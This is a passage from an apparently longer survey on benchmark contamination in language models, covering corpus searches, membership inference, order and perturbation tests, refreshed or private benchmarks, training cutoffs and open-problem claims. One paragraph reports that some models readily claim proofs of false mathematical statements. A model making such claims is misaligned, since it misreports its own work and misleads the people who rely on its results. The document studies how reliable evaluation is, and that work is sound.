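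Turning their 260 gigabytes of text into vectors took about two days on eight graphics processors. The pretraining portion of that text was a 1% sample, so converting the full corpus would take at most about 200 days on the same eight processors, or a few days on several hundred. That would be expensive for a university but would cost little compared with training a large model.

With different instructions, the judge could also look for other questions of the same kind or explanations of the same concept. The results would then depend heavily on which texts the researchers decide to count, because almost any text about fractions is some preparation for a fractions test.

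Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured a much broader trace, the match between the word frequencies of a corpus and those of a benchmark:

UCE(*Q*, *P*) = −Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*).

*Q*(*w*) is the share of the benchmark's words that are *w*, and *P*(*w*) is the share of the corpus's words that are *w*. A word that is 1 in 1,024 words of the corpus adds 10 bits each time the benchmark uses it, and one that is 1 in 4,096 adds 12. The average is lower if the corpus often uses the benchmark's vocabulary.

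Kim and colleagues pretrained models of up to 3.36 billion parameters on four corpora. On all ten benchmarks, corpora with lower UCE produced higher zero-shot accuracy. They then trained on the DCLM documents that best matched the vocabulary of seven benchmarks, keeping the number of training tokens fixed. Accuracy on those seven rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit that UCE fell, while accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend.

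The selected documents may also contain more questions like those in the test, so vocabulary may not be the cause. Still, two corpora that contain no test items can prepare a model very differently for the test.

### How much a clean search tells us

Suppose researchers search a random fraction *s* of a corpus that contains *n* copies of a test item. If the copies are scattered independently and the search recognises every copy it reaches, it misses the item with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For a 1% sample:

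| Copies in the corpus | Probability of missing all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

Finding no copies in a 1% sample is therefore good evidence that the corpus doesn't contain hundreds of them, but it barely reduces the chance that there is one. The chance of missing copies is higher if they are clustered, for example on a single website that the sample skips.

A search of the entire corpus can also be uninformative if it recognises few of the things it is meant to find. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's items have a semantic duplicate in the corpus. A search catches 6.5% of these items, a figure borrowed from the best single string-matching method in Spiesberger and colleagues' test on CodeForces, and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 items, 300 have a duplicate and the search flags 19.5 of them on average. That leaves 980.5 items with a clean result, of which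 280.5 have a duplicate:

280.5 / 980.5 = 28.6%.

The clean result lowers the probability that an item has duplicates from 30% to about 28.6%. A search that caught 90% of the items with duplicates would have lowered it to 4%. (The 6.5% applied to pairs of texts, so an item with several duplicates would be somewhat more likely to be caught.) A developer who reports that decontamination found nothing should therefore also report what share of known near copies the method can find.

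### Guessing from a model's probabilities

Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers use membership inference to estimate, from a model's outputs or probabilities, whether a given text was in it. Training on a text tends to raise the probability the model assigns to it, so a text with an unusually high probability may have been in the corpus.

Easy texts are also easy to predict without having been seen. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the hardest tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text from the corpus contains fewer. Their score is

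Min-K%(*x*) = (1/*E*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁),

where the sum covers the K% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, and *E* is the number of those tokens. A higher score suggests that the text was in the corpus. They set K to 20, so a ten-token sentence is scored on its two hardest tokens. If those had probabilities of 0.02 and 0.1, the score is (−3.91 − 2.30)/2 = −3.11. If they had 0.2 and 0.3, it is −1.41, and the second sentence looks more familiar.

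Researchers usually evaluate such scores with the AUC, the probability that a random text from the corpus scores higher than a random text from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Shi and colleagues' method averaged 0.72 on WikiMIA, a test they built from Wikipedia articles about events. The articles from the corpus were written before 2017, and the others after the start of 2023.

### Why membership inference often fails

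Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, repeated the test without the difference in dates. They used Pythia models, which are trained on the Pile, and compared texts from the Pile's training set with those from its test set. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, Min-K% scored 0.52 across the whole Pile, and the best of five methods scored 0.56. Only computer code gave values well above 0.6.

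They offer several reasons. Models usually train on each text about once, among billions of others, and the scores improved when models trained on the same data repeatedly. Texts from inside and outside the corpus also overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in the unseen Wikipedia texts appeared in the training set. And when Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in texts from the corpus, the methods classified the altered texts as unseen, often more confidently than texts that really were unseen. Membership inference can therefore miss a near copy as easily as string matching can.

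The earlier success probably came from the dates. Someone could do well on WikiMIA without a language model, for instance by checking whether an article mentions 2023. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) confirms that simple methods that never query the model can reliably tell the two groups apart in the usual tests. The same problem affects Shi and colleagues' AUC of 0.88 for books on GPT-3, because the books they used as unseen examples were all first published in 2023.

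According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% also tends to classify unseen text as training data if the text consists of common words, as many benchmark questions do. A later version, Min-K%++, corrects for how predictable each position is, but it needs probabilities for every token in the model's vocabulary, which companies seldom provide.

Newer work hasn't changed the picture much. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports average AUCs over five models of 0.56 to 0.62 for the two versions of its method, and 0.52 to 0.58 on paraphrased texts. *Gap-K%* (2026), another proposed method, still uses WikiMIA as one of its two tests. Other researchers are trying to improve the tests. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), for example, is a benchmark designed to control for confounders.

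### Stronger attacks

These methods may be too crude. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of the strongest known attacks, which compares the target model with others trained in the same way. They trained over 4,000 of these reference models on random halves of a dataset, so each text was in the training data of about half the models. They then checked whether the target model's loss on a text was more like the losses of the models that had trained on it or those that hadn't.

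With 128 reference models per attack and ordinary training, the AUC peaked at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and was 0.553 for the largest model, which had a billion. Repeating data again raised the AUC, from 0.620 to 0.744 when a 44-million-parameter model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

So membership inference on single texts is possible but weak, at least for models of this size. Outsiders also can't use it on a commercial model, because they can't train 128 copies of the model on data they have never seen.

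Testing many texts together is more promising. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference does work on language models if it combines evidence from many documents. Suppose a score separates single passages with an AUC of 0.55 and follows a bell curve of the same width for seen and unseen passages. Averaging it over 100 independent passages makes the separation ten times larger relative to the noise, which raises the AUC to about 0.90. A benchmark with a thousand questions seems well suited to this, but averaging also magnifies any other difference between the benchmark and the unseen questions used for comparison, so the two have to match closely in date, style and difficulty.

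Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* why a better score wouldn't be enough. Convincing evidence needs a known false-positive rate, which is how often the method would flag a model that had not trained on the text. Measuring that rate requires versions of the model trained without the text, but outsiders don't know what was in the training data, and retraining a large model is expensive. Testing other texts doesn't solve this, because they may differ from the text in question in ways that affect the score.

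Zhang and colleagues describe three sound alternatives: canaries, watermarks, and getting the model to reproduce the data. A canary is a random string that the owner hides in a text before publishing it. If the owner picked it from 1,000 equally likely candidates, a model that wasn't trained on the text has a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it the highest probability. But the owner has to add the canary before the data leaks, so this method can't help with benchmarks that are already public.

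### Whether a model prefers the original order

The order of a benchmark's questions can reveal that a model was trained on the benchmark, even if no canary string was added to it. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) bases a statistical test on this.

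1. They divide the benchmark into about 50 blocks of neighbouring questions.
2. They measure the log probability of each block in the published order.
3. They shuffle the questions within the block many times and average the log probabilities.
4. They subtract the shuffled average from the published-order value.
5. They test whether the difference, averaged over all blocks, is larger than chance would produce.

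The shuffled versions contain the same questions, so difficulty, topic and date can't explain a preference for the original order. The test therefore has a known false-positive rate, which ordinary membership inference lacks.

To find out how much exposure the test can detect, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. They detected every test set that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in a billion, but none of the three that appeared once. In a second experiment, the detection threshold was around four copies.

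They also tested LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B, Pythia and GPT-2 XL on public benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral on the ARC science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. They advise caution because this result is borderline significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The guarantee holds only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. In the medical audit described earlier, a model assigned a higher probability to the published order of one benchmark than to shuffled orders, but so did an older model with no known medical training, apparently because the file groups questions by the slide they come from. Benchmark designers could prevent this by shuffling their questions before publication, as Oren and colleagues recommend.

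The test also detects only exposure to the file in its published order. If a developer trained on each question separately, in random order, the model could have memorized every answer and still assign no higher probability to the published order than to any other. The test would also miss training on paraphrased or similar questions.

### Asking the model to complete a question

A completion test gives the model the beginning of a test item and checks whether it produces the rest. Oren and colleagues describe two versions. One prompts a model to write out examples from a named test set. The other gives the model the first part of a random example and has GPT-4 judge how close the completion is to the original.

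A word-for-word completion is persuasive evidence that a model saw a text only if the text was hard to predict. In the deletion experiment described earlier, Liu and colleagues' models still completed some passages after very strict filtering. One prompt listed "Friday, December 19 Saturday, December 20 Sunday," and the model correctly continued through the following Friday. Another began with George Washington's and John Adams's terms of office. A model that can continue a calendar or knows the presidents could complete these passages without having seen the particular page. ERNIE's recitation of HumanEval, including its misspelling, was much stronger evidence.

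Even when a model completes a question with text it could not have guessed, it may have learned that text from a near copy of the question. A model that fails to complete a question may still have learned its answer, since recognising the right option is much easier than reproducing the whole text.

### Changing the picture and the right answer

Researchers can also alter a test item so that a memorised answer becomes wrong. A model that can solve the problem should give the new answer, while one that relies on memory should repeat the old one. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by changing the numbers in mathematics problems their models had memorised.

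For vision-language models, changing the text may not be enough, because the model can still recognise the image. *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (Park, Cai and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the image. For example, a question might show a photograph of a road sign with a speed limit of 35 and offer the options 25, 35 and 45.

1. They randomly choose another option as the new correct answer, say 45.
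2. GPT-4o writes a detailed caption for a picture in which that answer is correct.
3. An image generator draws the picture from the caption, using the outlines of the original photograph to preserve its layout.
4. People discard pictures for which the question no longer has one clear answer.
5. The model answers the original and altered questions, and the method flags it as contaminated if it does worse on the altered ones.

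The fourth step removed many pictures, leaving only 440 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA, a benchmark about everyday scenes, and 495 of the 1,500 in MMStar.

To check the method on models known to be contaminated, Park and colleagues trained two open models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on the benchmarks for one to three passes. They used both standard fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The table shows MMStar accuracy in per cent.

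| Model | Original | Altered | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, clean | 37.8 | 69.3 | +31.5 |
| LLaVA, LoRA, 1 pass | 52.5 | 44.2 | −8.3 |
| LLaVA, standard, 3 passes | 50.7 | 37.0 | −13.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, clean | 62.0 | 78.2 | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, LoRA, 1 pass | 78.4 | 71.3 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, standard, 3 passes | 99.0 | 56.0 | −43.0 |

Park and colleagues' method correctly classified both clean models and all twelve contaminated versions. It also worked when the models had trained on paraphrased questions, though some drops were then only 1 to 3 points. An older method, which replaces the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions, missed all six contaminated versions of LLaVA.

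The altered questions are evidently much easier than the originals, since the clean LLaVA model gained over 30 points on them. Captions written with the answer in mind tend to make the relevant object large and clear. A drop in score is therefore more convincing evidence of contamination, but the method can miss mild cases. If memorised answers had raised LLaVA's original score by 10 points, it could still have scored higher on the altered questions and passed as clean.

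A test with real photographs avoids the problem. NaturalBench contains pairs of photographs for which the same question has different answers. The clean LLaVA model scored about 66% on both halves. Versions contaminated by training on one half scored up to 45.6 points lower on the other.

The weakest result is for the case most relevant to pretraining, in which Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into LLaVA's 665,000 ordinary training examples and trained for one pass. The method flagged the resulting model, which got 228 of the 440 original questions right and 220 of the altered ones, but a difference of eight questions could easily be chance. The clean model had got 229 of the originals right, so this exposure hadn't raised the score.

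The method only works on questions that can't be answered without the picture. It detects memorised items but not practice on the task, so a model trained on a million other photographs of road signs would read the new speed limit correctly and pass.

### Why exposure is easier to establish than its absence

If a model reproduces a long and arbitrary passage from a test set, its training data almost certainly contained the passage or a near copy. One such reproduction is enough evidence, even if a hundred other prompts produced nothing, but it doesn't show how the passage got into the data or how much it raised the model's score.

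A clean result cannot establish that the model had no exposure to the task. The model may have learned the answer without being able to recite the question, seen the file too few times for the order test to detect, or trained on a paraphrase. Combining several clean results gives limited extra assurance, because string matching, the order test and completion tests all depend on the original wording. All of them would miss a semantic duplicate or many similar exercises.

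A complete search of a complete corpus can establish that a particular string is absent, but this only supports a claim about exact copies. To show that the task is absent too, someone would have to recognise every text that could teach it.

### What developers could check and publish

Only the developer of a closed model can search its training corpus, and the tools to do it already exist. Liu, Blanton and colleagues note that OLMoTrace can work for any model whose provider has the full training data. The size of the corpus isn't a serious obstacle. Xu, Liu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days, or 19 hours on 1,500 machines.

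For each benchmark, a useful report would give the number of exact matches in the data from every stage of training, including post-training, and how many of them included the answer. It would also give the results of an embedding search and the share of planted near copies that the search found. Developers could also disclose how often they trained the model on each source, and whether they used the benchmark to choose the training mixture, which no search of the corpus would reveal.

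Developers may have good reasons not to publish the corpus. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that tracing tools make copyrighted text and personal information in training data easier to find. A developer could instead let outsiders submit new test questions and receive only the number of matches. This would be particularly useful to people designing a benchmark after the model was trained, who could check whether similar questions were already in the corpus.

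Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's search, and even honest developers make mistakes, as the bug in GPT-3's filtering showed. An independent auditor with access to the data could repeat the search. But if another company's model generated part of the training data, neither the developer nor the auditor could fully trace what the other model had learned from its own corpus.

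## Tasks made after the model, kept private or never solved before

Searching a corpus can't prove that a task is absent from it, but test designers can choose tasks that are unlikely to be there. Some write questions after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data is supposed to end. Others keep their questions secret, invent rules that nobody has used before, or pick problems that nobody has solved. Each choice rules out different levels of exposure.

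| Origin of the test | What it rules out, if it works | What the corpus may still contain |
|---|---|---|
| Written after the cutoff | The item itself | Near copies and any amount of practice on the task |
| Kept private | The item itself, until it leaks | Near copies and any amount of practice on the task |
| Invented rules or languages | The item, and probably any task that uses those rules | Other invented rules in the same format, and the component skills |
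| Open problems | A recognised solution | A solution that nobody has noticed, and the methods for finding one |

### New questions for old tasks

A refreshed benchmark gets new questions regularly, so that some are newer than the models being tested. *MathArena* (2025) introduced one based on recurring mathematics competitions, whose organisers already check that their problems are original. If a competition takes place after a model's release, the model can't have trained on its problems.

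By May 2026, the best models were scoring close to 100% on these competitions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on two high-school contests from that February and 98% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad in March. A year earlier, the best model released before that year's Olympiad had scored just under 5%. GPT-5.5 came out in April, after all three contests, so its scores are free of leakage only if its training data ended before them. But the older GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the same Olympiad, so leaked problems probably explain little of the rise.

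Even new contest problems test a familiar task, because the web holds thousands of past problems with solutions and developers train their models on them. A high score on this year's problems is good evidence that a model isn't reproducing memorized answers, but it doesn't show that the model can handle a kind of problem absent from its training data.

MathArena has also added questions from mathematical research. Each month, a language model drafts questions from the abstracts of new papers and checks, among other things, that the answers can't be derived from earlier work. A person then reviews the questions. GPT-5.5 answered 74% of them correctly without web search, which could have led it to the papers. These questions resemble ordinary practice material less than contest problems do, though a model's training data may well contain the papers' methods.

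Programming has similar benchmarks. *SWE-rebench* automatically collects tasks from public software projects, and Andriushchenko (2026), in *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, describes a selection of 860 that grows every month. According to AI-Radar (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of the 48 tasks added in January. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* update lists 65.3% for the same model on the 57 tasks added in February. GPT-5.2 rose by almost the same amount, from 51.0% to 64.4%, so the February tasks were probably easier. The difference between two batches this small also has a standard error of nearly 10 points.

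Refreshing a benchmark makes progress harder to track. *FutureBench* (2026) recommends testing models on both a fixed set of old questions and a new set, and reporting the scores separately. The old questions allow comparisons over time but become less trustworthy as newer models' training cutoffs pass the questions' dates.

New test questions can soon end up in a model's training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July 2026, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the model's training cutoff as May 2026. A question published in April could therefore have been in the training data of a model released three months later. LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, was still on its sixth release in July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru. That release dates from 2025, so it offers little protection against leakage in models whose training data runs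 into 2026.

Some designers combine new questions with secrecy. LiveBench replaces all its questions every six months and delays publishing the latest ones, according to UK Government BEIS's *LiveBench* page. The LiveBench paper's title once included "contamination-free", but the *LiveBench* conference version uses "contamination-limited". *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a test for agents that search the web, is due to be updated only once a year because fresh material is scarce and questions are expensive to write. At each update, its designers will drop any question that most leading models can answer without searching.

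*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) argues that search agents often guess an answer from memory and use the web only to confirm it. On its recent and obscure questions, models without web access got less than 2% right. Agents with web access scored much lower than on the older BrowseComp benchmark, and their ranking changed. People needed about as much effort to find the answers in both benchmarks, so the agents probably scored lower because memory helped them less, not because the searches were harder.

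A program can also generate new questions on demand. *EnigmaForge* (2026), which creates puzzles this way, points out that the questions don't have to be kept secret because there is no fixed set of them. But training on some of a generator's puzzles can prepare a model for the rest, as happened with the computer-generated murder mysteries described earlier.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Date-based tests require researchers to know when a model's training data ends. *BioStudyBench* (2026) relies on the cutoffs that developers state. For its eight models, these range from September 2025 to June 2026, so it uses only biomedical papers that appeared after June 2026. Its designers dated each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere and excluded 95 candidates that had earlier preprints.

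Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found in *Dated Data* that a model's stated training cutoff can be a poor guide to what the model has learned. They define the *effective cutoff* for a source such as Wikipedia as the date of the version the model fits best, and estimate it as follows.

1. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023.
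2. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. Perplexity is lower when a model finds a text more predictable.
3. They averaged the results for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%.
4. They took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

For models trained on the Pile, the method gave March 2020, which is the actual date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best fitted the versions from mid-2019.

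Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. New snapshots of the web contain many old pages, and more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. The tools developers use to remove duplicates also miss copies that differ only in details such as citation numbers. One model's developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model's training data still contained Wikipedia articles copied onto other sites.

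Estimates of a single model's training cutoff can differ by years. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which looks for a drop in accuracy on dated questions, puts the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at September 2023. OpenAI states July 2024, and prompting the model for its cutoff returns September 2021. The drop can be gradual, so *FinCutBench* (2026) estimates both when a model's financial knowledge starts to decline and a later boundary.

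For a test of unseen items, the relevant date is that of the newest document used in any stage of training, including post-training, and only the developer knows it. An effective cutoff can be much earlier, so researchers can't rely on it to choose unseen questions. RedPajama fitted the 2019 articles best but had also trained on the 2023 ones, so a question based on a 2022 article wouldn't have been unseen. Effective cutoffs are more useful for interpreting comparisons of old and new questions. If a model learned little from its final year of training data, it will answer questions from that year almost as if they were unseen, and the comparison will understate the effect of exposure.

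### Forecasts of events that have already happened

Forecasting future events seems ideal for testing models on unseen questions, because no corpus can contain the outcomes. Waiting for those outcomes is slow, so researchers often run backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events whose outcomes the researchers already know.

A model can answer a forecasting question from memory if its training data includes the outcome. On questions about share-price trends, *LEAF* (2026) reports that models performed 147% better in relative terms on data from before their cutoffs than on new data. Part of that gap may be because prices were easier to predict in the earlier period, January 2023 to June 2024. *WorldReasoner* (2026) found that models with recent cutoffs can look stronger than they are unless researchers exclude every question that opened before the tested model's cutoff.

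Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem, as the title of *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) suggests. *BioStudyBench* also rejects this approach, because models still use later knowledge when it is relevant to the answer.

A model can't remember the outcome of an event that happened after its training cutoff, but the question can still reveal it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that researchers often write their questions from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. If someone in 2026 writes a question, as if from 2024, about whether a little-known company will be sold by the end of 2025, they probably picked that company because it was sold. A forecaster who always expects dramatic news would do well on a test made of such questions but would predict real events poorly.

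Search engines can also cause leaks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a date-restricted search that returned an article on how the Electoral College works that was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021. In *LEAF*, automated searches leaked later information in 43 of 500 tasks, and an extra fact-checking step reduced this to 8.

*OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 search results that had passed its filter and found that 137 of them, or 1.37%, stated a fact from after the permitted date. That is a low rate per page, but agents read many pages. If an agent reads 50 results for one question and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − 0.0137)⁵⁰, or about 50%. (A leaked fact needn't concern the answer, so the share of spoiled questions would be lower.)

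Some backtests show no sign of leakage. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) had language models rank possible drug targets and checked the rankings against clinical trials. The models did almost equally well on trials from before and after their training cutoffs. The difference was −0.007 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.035 to 0.021. Remembering the trials therefore can't explain much of their performance, unless companies had announced many of the later trials before the cutoff. The task still wasn't new to the models, since they had presumably read a great deal about the diseases and targets.

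### Who sees a private test

A private test can be older than the model, as long as nobody trains on it. Comparing scores on private and public questions can also show how much a public benchmark overstates models' ability. Researchers wrote a non-public counterpart to the GSM8K maths problems, and some models, including versions of Mistral, were up to 13% less accurate on it than on the original. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence of contamination.

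Questions are difficult to keep private when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the developer receives every question. The developer could give the model to a trusted evaluator, but companies are reluctant to hand over valuable models. *EnigmaForge* mentions a benchmark that uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. These proofs let the benchmark's designers keep the answers secret while anyone can check the scoring, but whoever runs the model still sees the questions.

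Scores also reveal information about the answers. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and a developer can submit answers as often as they like. They submit one set of answers, change one answer and submit again. If the score goes up, the new answer is right, and if it goes down, the old one was. By repeating this for each question, they can learn every answer in at most 101 submissions without seeing any of the questions. In practice, developers are more likely to leak information by accident, by testing many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best.

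Mucsányi and colleagues suggest a hidden server that publishes the ranking of submissions but not their scores. A score on 100 questions has 101 possible values, so it can convey up to log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits, while a rank among ten competitors can convey at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. In the example above, changing one answer usually wouldn't change the ranking, so the developer would learn much less from each submission.

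Rankings slow information leakage but don't stop it. In the practitioner's view described earlier, a task stops being new once researchers choose methods by their results on it, so using a task to measure generalisation makes it unsuitable for that purpose. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore call benchmarks for generalisation to unseen kinds of data "contradictory".

Their example is *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, which trains a model on some styles of picture and tests it on another. The paper compares ways of hiding features from the model during training. Average accuracy on the unseen styles was 79.9% with no features hidden, 81.1% with random features hidden and 82.9% with the best strategy, which the paper adopts. Choosing the strategy this way leaks information about the unseen styles, and the strategy may suit this dataset better than others.

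Besides hiding scores, Mucsányi and colleagues recommend updating test sets over time. They also consider redefining the problem to openly allow some validation on the target data. New questions replace the ones developers have used up, but developers still know what the task is.

### Publishing a test without its text

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmarks in a form that lets models answer the questions but not learn from them. Their idea relies on two vectors, a key and a value, that each layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, computes for every token. Once the model has stored these vectors, it can continue the text without reading it again, but training normally requires the text itself.

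1. The benchmark's designers run each question through a widely used "anchor" model.
2. They save its keys and values, plus one more vector for the last token.
3. They publish these numbers instead of the question, together with the correct answer in plain text.
4. Researchers who want to test another model convert the numbers into that model's own format, using a mathematical mapping between the two models.
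5. The second model generates an answer, and they compare it with the published one.

The paper proposes such a benchmark but doesn't build one. It acknowledges that attackers can sometimes reconstruct a text from stored keys and values, especially with older transformer designs. Converting the numbers may introduce errors, and readers can't inspect the questions for mistakes. The files are also large. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 100,000 tokens take up 50 gigabytes, which compression could reduce to about 350 megabytes. The scheme suits single questions better than conversations or agents, where the input depends on what the model did before.

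The protection against deliberate training also seems weaker than the paper suggests. If a model can use the stored vectors to calculate the probability of the published answer, a developer can train the model to raise that probability. Someone might also recover the question by adding an instruction to repeat it. The scheme would work better against accidental exposure, since a web crawler would find no readable questions in the files. It wouldn't prevent training on the task, because each benchmark would come with sample questions in plain text.

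### Invented languages and puzzles

Test designers can invent new rules as well as new questions. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write in fictional languages, giving them descriptions of the languages but no examples. To test the claim that such models only reproduce superficial patterns in text, they chose rules that work against those patterns. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen with and without a reasoning mode, OLMo and Llama, with 50 answers per model for each set of rules.

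One experiment used letter pairs that are rare in English. The models wrote an ordinary story, an ordinary story after seeing a list of the rare pairs, and a story in a language built from those pairs. The table shows the median share of letter pairs in the output that were on the list.

| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story after seeing the list | Story in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
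| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen (reasoning) | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama (base model) | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The first three models used the pairs mainly when the instructions called for them, so seeing the list alone doesn't explain the result. A model could still get a high share by stringing the pairs together into meaningless text.

The translation experiments are a stricter test because they have answer keys. In the first, the models had to apply about 15 rules to translate between two invented languages. For example, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in one language and the future in the other, so copying it would change the meaning. All the models' translations were closer to the correct one than random strings were.

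The second translation task had about 17 rules, and its answers shared no characters with the prompt. On a measure of similarity to the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with reasoning had a median of 0.65, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen produced some exact matches, which are very unlikely to be luck.

Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight public training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one of the strings, which appeared a few times in unrelated contexts. This makes exposure to the exact items implausible, though the training data of GPT-4o and Qwen isn't public. The search can't rule out that the models saw similar exercises, and the web has plenty of material on invented languages and translation puzzles. The results are good evidence that some models can apply an unfamiliar combination of rules from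 a description, but the individual skills, such as marking tense with an ending or changing word order, were almost certainly familiar.

The best-known test with new rules is ARC-AGI, which Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. Because the rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, memorizing one solution shouldn't be enough to solve another puzzle.

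The format and many of the puzzles, however, are public. When OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, the foundation that runs the test disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the public training puzzles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that Anthropic had trained only on the public training set, then corrected this to a mixture of the public training and test sets. The published score came from a "semi-private" set that wasn't in the training data.

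A high score on those puzzles is evidence that a model can find new rules in a format it has practised, but not that it would do equally well in an unfamiliar one. The foundation has since released ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids-and-examples format with interactive games that come without instructions. Changing the format makes earlier practice less useful, at least until developers train on similar games.

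### Problems that nobody had solved

If no one knows the answer to a question, no corpus should contain it, but it is hard to be sure that no one knows. In October 2025, the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He deleted the announcement after Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers with the solutions. Bloom had marked the problems as "open" because he didn't know of those papers.

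The episode showed that GPT-5 was useful for searching the literature, but it wasn't evidence that the model could solve open problems. The problems only appeared to be unseen. A list of open problems depends on what its editor has read, and specialists can overlook a published solution to an obscure problem for decades.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is a method for linear programming (finding the best solution under linear constraints) in which the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have.

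The other is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns walks along the edges of a polyhedron from one corner to another. On a cube, three edges are always enough to get from any corner to any other. The conjecture held that the number of edges needed grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. The mathematician Gil Kalai discusses the disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026), and it has also passed the proof checker Lean.

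Lean can verify that a proof is correct but not that it is new, and the Erdős solutions were correct too. Specialists had worked on the Hirsch problem for decades, which is better evidence of novelty because they are much less likely to have missed a published solution to it than to one of hundreds of lesser-known questions.

An answer to an open problem is worth little without a proof that people or software can check, since a random guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. The check is needed because models can be too willing to claim a proof. When MathArena asked models to prove false statements based on recent papers, GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof in 72% of cases, but Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided it in only 16%.

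Even when a problem has never been solved before, a model's training data may contain the methods needed to solve it. In 2010, Francisco Santos disproved the original Hirsch conjecture, which set a stricter limit on the number of edges, by constructing a counterexample in 43 dimensions. Kalai ran a public online collaboration on the polynomial version the same year. A model trained on the web was very likely trained on text about both. Mathematicians would have to go through the proof and identify which constructions and lemmas already existed to determine what was new. Even if all of them existed, nobody had combined them into a disproof before, so the model can't have copied the argument as a whole.

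Open problems are also a poor measure of how often a model succeeds. Developers announce the solutions they find but seldom publish the list of problems they tried, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. Outsiders could do so if developers fixed the list in advance and reported every attempt. Once a proof is published, it can enter the training data of later models, so the problem is then a reliable test only for models trained on older text.

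## Training models on corpora with the task left out

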